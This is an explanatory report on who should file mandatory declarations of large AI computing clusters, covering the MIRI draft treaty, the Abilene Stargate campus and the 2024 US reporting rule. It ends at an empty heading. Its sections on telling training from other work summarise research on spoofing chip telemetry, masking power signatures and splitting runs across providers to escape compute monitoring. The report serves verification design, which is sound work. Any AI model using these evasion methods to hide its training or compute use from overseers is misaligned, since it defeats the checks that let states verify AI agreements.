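# Who should declare a large AI computing cluster: the building owner, the cloud provider or the AI developer

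## What a compute declaration is and which companies stand behind a cluster

Companies train and run the largest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips networked together in data centres. A compute declaration is a mandatory report to a national authority that such a cluster exists, where it is, what hardware it holds and, in some proposals, what work it does. The declarant is the party legally required to file the report and answerable for it.

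Interest in declarations comes mainly from proposals for international agreements on AI. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to know where each other's chips are, and a list of declared sites would give inspectors a place to start. Finding chips that are missing from the list is harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared facilities a critical challenge for agreements that restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. A government can also ask for this information without a treaty, as the US government proposed to do in 2024.

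### Where the proposals stand

No treaty of this kind is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the international proposals are at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". They include an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an agreement on secure chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "pause button" for computing power that would rely partly on chip registries. Two more papers followed in July. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers verification and enforcement, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) covers the objectives of such agreements and exit from them.

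Governments have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for notifying each other of incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism and that neither is a form of arms control. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is Washington's current term for AI). The supply chain accord concerns theft, smuggling and attacks on infrastructure. Later that month the US Treasury Secretary said the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*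 notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. None of these steps would require a company to declare a cluster, so anyone drafting a declaration law has to work from researchers' texts.

### What the MIRI draft asks of states

One such text is a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it does not exist and describe many of their thresholds as best guesses.

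The draft treaty bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. To make those limits checkable, each state must ensure that every cluster above a small size is in a facility that the state has declared to the treaty's technical body and opened to inspection. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval.

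All of these duties fall on "each Party", meaning each state, but companies hold the information. No ministry keeps the serial numbers of the chips in a private data centre. A treaty ordinarily creates no duty for a company until the state adopts an implementing law, which is a domestic statute or regulation that makes private parties do what the treaty requires of the state. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. Congress passed an implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, which the Commerce Department backed with regulations, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

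An implementing law has to say who files the declaration, but the draft gives little guidance on this. Its commentary says states "can legally require reporting of all chip clusters larger than 16 H100s" but doesn't specify who must report. An appendix on locating chips is more specific, stating that "all individuals and organizations with clusters" above the threshold must declare them to domestic authorities. But a company "with" a cluster could be one that owns the chips, houses them, runs them or rents them. The article on verifying how chips are used lists workload declarations by the "CCC operator" (CCC stands for covered chip cluster), but the draft never defines "operator".

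The gap does little harm in a treaty, since states have different company and property laws and may want to fill it differently. It is serious in a statute with penalties, because each company could plausibly think the duty falls on another, or several could file inconsistent accounts of the same chips. There would be little time to sort this out afterwards, because the appendix calls for monitoring of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents to begin on the day the agreement takes effect.

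### What counts as one cluster

The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. The MIRI draft sets it at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A set of chips is a "covered chip cluster" if its combined capacity exceeds 16 of these units, or 15,824 trillion operations per second. It also qualifies if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

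The threshold is low for industry but high for households, since 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and chips running at half their theoretical maximum speed. Under those assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared set just under the threshold could therefore carry out a training run that requires approval, but could not practically carry out a prohibited one.

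The threshold applies to chips taken together, so the law also needs a rule for which chips to add up. Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these tests:

- they are physically co-located;
- the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

Under the draft treaty, servers in the same building count as one cluster even if no cable connects them. The draft gives the example of three servers with eight H100s each. This broad rule makes it harder to escape the treaty by dividing a large installation into small ones on paper. But it also combines the chips of unrelated companies, doing unrelated work, into one cluster, and the landlord may then be the only company connected to all of it.

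An implementing law would have to resolve other ambiguities in the wording. "Physically co-located" covers one building, but the draft does not specify whether it covers neighbouring buildings on one campus. The definition also opens with "any set of AI chips", which, read literally, would include chips scattered across a country and make the networking tests pointless. That can hardly be the intended meaning, because another article lets small stocks of chips stay undeclared as long as nobody aggregates or networks them past the threshold. A law that adopted the definition by reference would also need to specify which of two versions it meant, because the web version, *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, has no memory test and rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations.

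Here, a cluster is a set of AI chips that a law treats as one unit because they are networked together or, under definitions like MIRI's, merely housed together.

### The layers of a cluster and who holds them

A working cluster needs land, a building, a power supply, chips, an operator and a user. These can all come from one company, or each from a different one.

The landlord owns or runs the building and provides space, power, cooling and physical security. A landlord whose customers install their own equipment is called a colocation operator. The cloud provider runs the AI hardware and sells access to it. It may be a hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud companies) or a smaller specialist, and it may be the landlord's tenant. The AI developer trains or runs models on the cluster, usually as the cloud provider's customer. Some developers rent whole machines and control the software,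 an arrangement called bare-metal rental, so the provider sees less of what the machines do. The chip owner holds legal title to the chips but may have no part in running them.

| Arrangement | Building | Title to the chips | Running the hardware | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm does everything | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Cloud provider in a leased hall | Landlord | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | AI developer |
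| Developer's own chips in a leased hall | Landlord | AI developer | AI developer | AI developer |
| Chips with a finance company | Landlord | Finance company | Cloud provider | AI developer |

When a single firm fills every layer, the choice of declarant is easy, except for which subsidiary should sign. The least familiar arrangement is the sale-leaseback, in which a company sells an asset to a financier and rents it back. This frees cash while the company goes on using the asset. The trade press, including Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), already covers sale-leasebacks in the data-centre business. If a company does the same with its chips, the financier owns them but may never enter the building.

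MIRI's proposed treaty (Scher and colleagues) would leave these arrangements in place. Individuals and organisations could keep their chips and use them for permitted work under monitoring, and large data centres could stay where they are. However, clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities, where their owners could access them remotely. Many small owners who now keep chips on their own premises would become tenants, which would add to the cases in which owner and landlord are different companies.

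### The chain at Abilene, Texas

The data-centre campus at Abilene, which OpenAI calls the flagship site of its Stargate programme, shows how many companies can stand behind one cluster. Lancium's part "begins and ends" with finding the land and providing the power infrastructure, writes Robb (2025) in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, after an interview with the company's chief executive. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, is constructing the buildings on Lancium's land, and it and its partners raised $11.6 billion for them, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*. Oracle, the cloud provider, leases the site and runs it on OpenAI's behalf, according to *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*, from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Oracle also installs the Nvidia-based servers that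 OpenAI uses to train and deploy its models, according to a story reposted on SoylentNews.

In March 2026, two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running and six were under construction, with a planned total of about 1.2 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). A company can lease the chips it installs and runs, so doing that work does not show that it owns them.

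In the same month, after OpenAI had decided against expanding at Abilene, Microsoft took on two more buildings that Crusoe is constructing next to the first eight. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) puts the combined capacity of the ten buildings at 2.1 gigawatts. If "co-located" extends to a campus, the MIRI definition would count Microsoft's chips and those Oracle runs for OpenAI as a single cluster, even though they serve competing companies.

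A campus's name is a poor guide to which companies stand behind it. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* lists the same campus as Stargate Site 1, Lancium Clean Campus and Crusoe Abilene Campus. The Stargate label does not show who the legal parties are either. heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that the construction apparently lies outside the joint venture of that name and proceeds without the investor SoftBank, while WTOP News lists SoftBank as an investment partner. Three companies could file under three names, and an official would have to guess that they meant one place. A cluster identifier, a unique number that stays with one physical cluster, would let the authority match such filings.

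The division of labour also varies from site to site. Lancium and Crusoe plan another gigawatt-scale campus at Childress, Texas, again on Lancium's land and with Crusoe as builder. Lancium will also manage the facility there, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026). A law that assigned the duty by type of company ("the land developer", "the builder") would therefore apply to companies with different functions at the two sites.

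### A model case

The possible declarants are easier to compare in a simpler case with invented companies and round numbers. A landlord owns a hall with 160 megawatts of IT power, which is power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. Cloud providers A and B are its tenants, and each runs 60,000 H100 chips there. A finance company owns A's chips, while B owns its own. One AI developer rents all of A's chips and 30,000 of B's, and other customers use the rest.

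| Party | Relation to the chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Houses and powers them | 120,000 |
| Cloud provider A | Runs them | 60,000 |
| Cloud provider B | Owns and runs them | 60,000 |
| Finance company | Owns them; A runs them | 60,000 |
| AI developer | Rents them from A and B | 90,000 |

The power figure is realistic. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone take 84 megawatts, which leaves 76 for the rest of the servers, the network and some reserve.

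The number of clusters in the hall depends on the definition. Under the MIRI draft there is one cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7,500 times the threshold. Without the co-location test there are two clusters of 60,000 each, provided that A and B keep their networks apart. But if the developer arranged a fast link between its machines at A and B and trained one model across both, the two networks would meet the remaining tests and become one cluster. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, the developer's 90,000 chips working together would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in a little over three hours, and A's 60,000 chips alone would reach it in less than five.

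A law could make any of these parties the declarant, but another party will probably hold some of the facts. The law can therefore impose an information-supply duty, which requires another party to give the declarant the facts it lacks. Where several parties are eligible to file, the statute ranks them in an order of precedence to determine which one must.

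## What the landlord, the cloud provider and the developer each know

No party in the model hall could complete a full declaration from its own records. The declaration would cover the location and chip details in the MIRI register, plus power capacity, the chips' owner, the customers, the type of work, the computing power consumed and the purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists a similar range of things that states could verify, including chip totals, energy use, location and field of application.

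For cloud provider A's chips, and with the developer as an ordinary cloud customer, the four companies involved would know roughly the following:

| Field | Landlord | Cloud provider | AI developer | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Knows | Knows | Often knows only the region | Knows from the lease, unless the chips have moved |
| Power capacity | Knows for the whole site | Knows for its own space | Cannot tell | Can infer a minimum from its chips |
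| Chip model and count | Can infer a range | Knows | Knows for the chips it rents | Knows for the chips it owns |
| Serial numbers | Cannot tell | Knows | Often cannot tell | Knows if the purchase or lease papers list them |
| Network links | Knows the cables it installs | Knows for its own network | Knows the links its work uses | Cannot tell |
| Chip owner | Cannot tell | Knows | Usually cannot tell | Knows |
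| Customers | Knows its tenants | Knows its direct customers | Knows its own users | Knows the company leasing the chips |
| Type of workload | Can partly infer, with a fast meter | Can infer | Knows | Cannot tell |
| Compute consumed | Can infer a loose limit from energy use | Can estimate for each customer | Knows for all its providers together | Cannot tell |
| Purpose | Cannot tell | Knows what the customer declares | Knows | Cannot tell |

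There is published research on the cloud provider's records. The entries for the landlord and the developer mostly follow from what each does and what its contracts usually record, so they will vary from site to site.

### Address and power capacity

The landlord and the cloud provider both know where the chips are, down to the hall and the row. A cloud customer often chooses only a region, and the provider chooses the building. A developer that takes over a whole site knows where it is, as OpenAI does with its flagship cluster at Abilene. A finance company will normally have an address in its lease, but it learns of a later move only if the lease requires notice.

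The landlord sells power capacity, so its contracts state how many megawatts each tenant may draw. In the model hall, cloud providers A and B each know their own share, but only the landlord knows that the total is 160 megawatts. The form would need to define "power capacity", because a site's grid connection is larger than its IT power, and tenants usually draw less than they have reserved.

### How many chips 160 megawatts could feed

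A landlord that knows only how much power the hall can supply can estimate the number of chips by dividing that figure by the power each server draws. NVIDIA rates its DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. If all 160 megawatts went to such servers, the hall could power about 15,700 of them, or 125,500 chips. The model case has 15,000 servers, which would draw up to 153 megawatts, and 120,000 chips, so the landlord's estimate would be less than 5% too high.

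The estimate would be that close only because the landlord guessed the equipment correctly. Suppose the tenants had instead installed GB200 NVL72 racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. Reasonable working figures are 120 kilowatts per rack and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, though a drafter should check both against current specifications. The hall could then power about 1,330 racks.

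| Equipment assumed | Power per unit | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 servers | 10.2 kW per server | 125,500 | 125,500 |
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 120 kW per rack (working figure) | 96,000 | 240,000 |

The hall with newer equipment would have about a quarter fewer chips but almost twice the computing capacity. If its racks drew 130 kilowatts each, the capacity would still be about 221,000 H100-equivalents. The chip generation therefore affects capacity far more than the exact power rating of the racks does. A hall full of ordinary servers, or one still half empty, would have the same power contract.

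The estimate also depends on which equipment the power figure covers. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document, gives a typical consumption of 5.6 kilowatts for the board that carries the eight H100s. Dividing the hall's power by that figure, and counting eight chips per board, gives about 228,600 chips. This is far too many because the hall must also power the fans, main processors and network cards in each server.

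A company could overstate its computing capacity by mixing two kinds of rating when it converts chips into H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but according to a footnote this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Without sparsity the figure is half that, roughly the 989 trillion in the MIRI draft. A company that divided a new chip's sparse rating by 989 trillion would report twice the true capacity. The law should therefore specify which rating to use, or the authority should publish a conversion table.

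A landlord can narrow its estimate from the power in each rack. According to NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*, a rack typically holds four DGX H100 servers, which comes to about 41 kilowatts. A tenant that orders 120 kilowatts and liquid cooling for each rack is very unlikely to be installing these air-cooled servers. But the same document allows for racks with fewer servers. A 20-kilowatt rack could hold two H100 servers or no AI chips.

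Near the MIRI threshold, the landlord's power data would help little. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that draw about 20 kilowatts, and a tenant could easily use that much for something else. Power data is much stronger evidence of a covered cluster in a large hall. If just 1% of the 160 megawatts fed H100 servers, the hall would contain about 1,250 chips, or 78 times the threshold. The landlord of such a hall can tell that a covered cluster may well be present, but needs its tenants' help to determine the cluster's size.

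### Serial numbers, network links and ownership

The cloud provider installs and repairs the machines, so it knows which chip models they contain and how many there are. It also has reason to record serial numbers, for instance to make warranty claims. Nvidia's DGX H100 server has a separate port for remote management, which lets an administrator monitor the machine without going through its operating system.

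The developer knows the type and number of chips it rents, because it pays for them on that basis. It often doesn't know their serial numbers, because a cloud contract usually promises a quantity of a certain type of chip, and the provider can replace a faulty server with another. A customer that controls the whole machine may be able to read the serial numbers with software, but it still couldn't list the provider's spare chips on the site or the chips rented to other customers.

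A leases its 60,000 chips from a finance company, so it knows who owns them. The landlord sees A's name on the contract for the space and has no reason to ask who owns the chips. The finance company's purchase or lease papers may list the chips' serial numbers, which an authority could compare with A's own list. The authority could not check B's 60,000 chips this way, because B both owns and runs them.

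Each provider knows its own network, but it's harder to say who knows about a link between two providers. Such a link can make their clusters count as one under the MIRI tests. If the AI developer connected its machines at provider A to those at provider B, it would know about the link, and each provider would know about its own end. The landlord would also know about the link if it installed the cable between the two tenants' areas, but it wouldn't necessarily know what the cable was for or how much data it carried.

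### What cloud providers' records contain

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what cloud providers could tell a regulator. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six commercial ones between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the data into five groups:

- Customer details include names, billing addresses, payment data and IP addresses. Providers collect these already, though customers can falsify many of them.
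- Billing records show which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours. Customers can hardly alter these.
- Data on the cluster include power consumption and the traffic between machines. Providers already collect them to keep the service running.
- Data on individual machines include how busy the chips and their memory are. Some providers collect these, and the tools to do so exist.
- Code, training data and training settings belong to the customer. Providers typically cannot inspect or keep them.

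The cloud provider can make a first estimate of the compute a customer has used from billing records alone. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time in seconds, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose the developer in the model case rents A's 60,000 H100s for 45 days. At peak speed throughout, the chips would perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations. At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25.

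A more exact method replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements, such as the number of instructions each chip has executed or the amount of data moving in and out of its memory. Both methods give an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

The law or the authority needs to fix the chip speed and default utilisation that all providers assume. Otherwise, two honest providers could report quite different totals for identical rentals. Heim and colleagues calculate that about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would take 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. With the MIRI draft's speed for the H100, the same calculation gives 57 days.

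The provider can also estimate the type of work. A customer that rents tens of thousands of tightly connected chips is probably training a large model, and usage patterns can support that guess. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to keep the chips steadily busy and to produce regular traffic between machines but little outside traffic. They proposed that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing and then check the answers against the technical data.

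Without access to code and data, a cloud provider cannot verify which model a customer is training, on what dataset, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues regard direct access as unacceptable because it would expose confidential material. Contracts and privacy law may also limit disclosure of the data that the provider does hold.

### Telling training from other work

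Heim and colleagues had limited evidence that classification would work in practice. They cited a classifier that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly generated the data for such tests themselves, on a few hardware configurations. A 5% error rate might also be too high for a commercial service if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In 2026, three groups tested classification further, using measurements taken at increasing distances from the chip.

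In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. These readings do not reveal the customer's code or data.

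Over five rounds, the researchers then disguised training as something else and improved the classifier in response. In the last round, the evader could study how the classifier worked, and its new disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Even after retraining on similar tricks, the classifier caught only 43–87% of disguised training of a kind it hadn't seen, but it caught at least 99.6% of cases in which several chips worked together. The largest machines tested had eight chips, so the results don't establish how well the method would work on a cluster of 60,000.

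The method also fails completely if someone falsifies the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while running something else. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million samples a second. From five seconds of data, their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

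Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, even with no prior examples of that disguise. It caught 48–88% under the fourth, and at least 98% after they added a rule for that case. Such a probe needs physical access to the servers and probably continuous supervision. A landlord could hardly attach one to its tenants' equipment without their agreement.

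A landlord controls the building's electricity meters. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether readings for a whole building could reveal AI training. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. The speed of the cycle drifts, so they used a method that tracks it as it changes. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

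A landlord would face three obstacles in using that result to make a declaration. First, the meter must take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. A meter that records only what billing requires would be far too slow. Second, a meter for the whole model hall would cover both A and B, so the landlord would need separate meters to know whose chips were training. Third, other work, including some large batches of inference, can produce the same cycle. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording also means about three false alarms a day, although Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining the recordings over time.

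Of eight tested ways to hide the signal, only extreme variation in the work per cycle often succeeded. The most effective version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In a test with a small model, the disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93%.

All of the power data came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked their model of inference against real measurements. Batteries could also smooth out the cycle before it reached the meter, and a data centre might install them to help the grid, with no intent to hide anything. The meter is even less useful for measuring how much training took place, because total energy use only loosely limits the possible compute when an operator is trying to deceive.

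The accuracy figures from the three experiments are not directly comparable, because the tasks, hardware and recording times differed. Together they suggest that a provider with trustworthy readings can usually recognise ordinary training, and that a landlord with special equipment might be able to. They don't justify relying on either company's classification alone to fill in the "type of workload" field. The customer knows what the workload is and can declare it, and the technical data can be used to check that declaration.

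Even that check may weaken. High-precision arithmetic is already an unreliable sign of training rather than inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models with low-precision arithmetic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the technical patterns of training and inference may converge more broadly, as developers now improve results by spending more compute while a model is answering. A declaration form that offers only training and inference as options could soon be out of date.

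### Bare-metal rental, encryption and resale

In an ordinary cloud service, the provider usually runs a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system that divides and controls the machine. Heim and colleagues mention the hypervisor as one place to measure how hard the chips are working. With bare-metal rental, the provider has no such layer, so it may lose the detailed readings from inside the machine or get them only through software that the customer could change.

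In Rahman and Tajdari's study, the cloud customer controls its own programs but not the host machine's operating system or hardware. A bare-metal customer does control the operating system, so the provider cannot assume the classifier's 98.2% accuracy unless the chips protect the readings from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari say that such a classifier needs protected readings, a secure channel for sending them and monitoring software that nobody can secretly replace.

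A provider that rents out bare-metal machines still has the billing records, and it can measure each machine's power consumption and the traffic between machines. It may also keep control of the remote-management port. From these it can calculate an upper limit on compute and see which machines are working together. Bare-metal rental therefore limits what the provider can declare about workload far more than what it can declare about location, chip count and serial numbers.

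When a customer encrypts its network traffic, the cloud provider can no longer read the content but can still see how much data moves, when, and between which machines. Confidential computing, which H100s already include, also protects code and data inside the chip while the chip processes them. It doesn't hide the rental of 60,000 chips or the electricity they use.

In principle, a developer could also use confidential computing to support its declaration, by proving that it had run a certain test or avoided a certain dataset without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the protection is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

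Resale mainly affects the "customers" field. If a cloud provider rents 30,000 chips to a reseller, it knows the reseller but may never learn who uses the machines. A provider could also have a complete customer list without knowing that most of the names belong to one developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating the work of many apparently separate customers.

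Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers adopt the stricter identity checks banks use for high-risk clients, which aim to identify the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so such checks would be manageable for the largest rentals, but they would be much harder at a threshold of 16 H100s. A form should at least list the direct customer and the final user separately, and let the provider mark the final user as unknown instead of guessing.

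### What only the developer knows

The developer decides what the work is for, and may change that purpose after the rental begins. A cloud provider may correctly conclude that its customer is training a large model, but the same activity could produce a translation system or a model for designing proteins. The provider can pass on what the developer says about the purpose, but the landlord has no contract with the developer under which to ask.

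Only the developer can know the full size of a run that it has spread over several providers. Suppose the developer in the model case uses A's 60,000 chips and 30,000 of B's for one 45-day run. Under the same assumptions as before, A would calculate 7.8 × 10^25 operations and B 3.9 × 10^25. Neither total reaches 10^26, the reporting threshold in a US executive order that was in force until January 2025, but the whole run comes to 1.2 × 10^26.

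A developer would not evade the MIRI draft's much lower limit by splitting a run between two such large providers, because B's 30,000 chips alone would pass it in less than ten hours on the draft's assumptions. Splitting would help more if the developer used many small clusters.

Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the machines had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that need much less communication, which makes it easier to divide a run among providers. A provider might notice unusual amounts of data going to certain outside addresses, but it would struggle to interpret this traffic unless the other providers shared their information. The developer might also disguise the traffic, or rent the rest of the capacity it needs in another country.

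The authority can check a developer's account against the providers' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking that declarations of work are accurate and that the declared compute adds up to the total expected from measurements such as power use. In the model case, the developer would declare what it did with 90,000 chips, and A and B would confirm the number of chips and the rental period. If the declared jobs accounted for only half of the compute, the authority would know to ask about the other half, which might be idle time or an undeclared run.

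## Wording the legal test that identifies the declarant

A statute identifies the declarant with a verb and an object, as in "any person who operates a cluster". Changing either word can move the duty to a different company. In the model hall, for example, the landlord owns the data centre, but the finance company and cloud provider B own the chips.

### What each verb would catch

The table below applies six verbs to the chips in the model hall, leaving the building aside.

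| Verb | Landlord | Cloud provider A | Cloud provider B | Finance company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possess | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Arguable with bare-metal rental |
| Acquire | No | Arguable, as it leases | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Operate | No | Yes | Yes | No | Arguable with bare-metal rental |
| Control | In part, through power and doors | Yes | Yes | Only if A defaults | In part, through the workload |
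| Use | No | Only for its own work | Only for its own work | No | Yes |

Ownership is usually the easiest to prove, because a sale leaves an invoice and a payment. But an ownership test would make the finance company declare A's chips, which it may never have seen. If B sold its chips to a financier and leased them back, the duty would pass to the financier even though nothing in the hall had changed.

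It isn't always clear who owns leased equipment, either. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted for commercial transactions, treats some leases as disguised loans. If A cannot cancel its lease and can keep the chips at the end for a nominal price, then under the Code A owns the chips and the finance company is a lender with a claim on them. One clause in the lease could therefore determine whether A or the finance company must file.

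Possession ordinarily means physical control together with an intention to exclude others. A possesses the chips it leases, much as a driver possesses a leased car. It is less clear whether the landlord also possesses them. A warehouse possesses the goods its customers store there, but a landlord doesn't normally possess its tenants' furniture. Colocation resembles both, since the tenant locks its own cage while the landlord guards the building and may send technicians to handle the machines.

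Acquiring is an event, so a test based on it suits a duty to give advance notice but is a weak basis for a standing register. A company that already had its chips when the law took effect would have nothing to report until it acquired more.

The word "operate" comes closest to describing the daily work that generates the records a declaration needs, but several companies operate some part of a cluster. The landlord operates the building, company A operates the machines, and a developer renting bare-metal servers operates the software on them. European reporting rules for data centres apply the word to the building.

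"Control" is the broadest verb. The landlord can cut the power, A can disconnect a customer, the developer decides what the chips compute, and the finance company can take the chips back if A stops paying. A parent company also controls its subsidiaries in the company law sense. If the test left "control" undefined, every party could argue that another party had more of it.

A test based on who "uses" the cluster would cover the developer, but also every customer that rents a single machine from B. The verb suits questions about workload and purpose. If it also determined who must declare a cluster's existence and location, the duty would fall on companies that may know only which region their machines are in.

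### The US proposal of 2024

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tried a combination of verbs in a rule it proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have carried out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, by using Defense Production Act powers to collect information from industry.

Each "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was doing either of two things or planned to do so within six months. One was training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. The other was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large computing cluster. The cluster had to meet two conditions:

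- its machines were connected, directly or through one another, by links faster than 300 gigabits per second;
- its theoretical maximum for AI training was more than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity.

Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to supply anything missing from an answer and seven days to clarify a complete answer. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm that for seven quarters.

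BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It judged the effect on small businesses using the industry category for computing infrastructure and web hosting. These details suggest that BIS had cloud providers and AI developers in mind rather than property companies or banks, but none of them is part of the legal test.

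The rule did not define "acquiring", "developing" or "possession", so it left open who had to report a cluster. It did define a dozen other terms, including "company", "AI model", "United States" and "knowledge", although its operative paragraphs never used "knowledge".

Cloud provider A's 60,000 H100s would pass the threshold at their 8-bit speed but not at their 16-bit speed, and the rule didn't specify which to use. If the 8-bit speed applied, A would come into possession of a cluster when it took delivery of the chips and connected them. The finance company acquired the same chips, so it might have to report too. But it could argue that it had bought unconnected hardware and that no cluster existed until A built the network.

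"Developing" is no clearer. It could mean assembling servers into a network, as Oracle does at Abilene, or constructing the site, the usual sense for a data-centre developer such as Crusoe.

The rule also had no provision for a cluster held by several companies. If the AI developer joined its machines at A and B with a fast enough link, the definition would treat all 120,000 chips in the hall as one cluster, because it counted machines connected through other machines. A and B would each possess half of the cluster, but the developer might be the only company that had "developed" the whole, because it had arranged the link. The rule would not have required one of them to file for the others, or excused the others once one had filed.

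### An event or a continuing state

The executive order required reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The proposed rule changed "possess" to "coming into possession", which describes an event rather than a continuing state. Under the order, A would have a duty to report for as long as it held the chips, but under the rule it might report their arrival once and then confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report, while still running 60,000 chips.

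BIS probably didn't intend this. Its explanatory notes say that a company would keep reporting for as long as it met the requirements, but the operative text does not clearly say so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called the text unclear on the same point and proposed that companies simply confirm that a reported cluster was still running.

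An implementing law for the MIRI draft treaty would need two kinds of verb. A verb for a continuing activity, such as "operates", suits the register of clusters, while the advance notice of a chip transfer has to depend on a verb for an event.

### How lawyers and commenters understood the proposal

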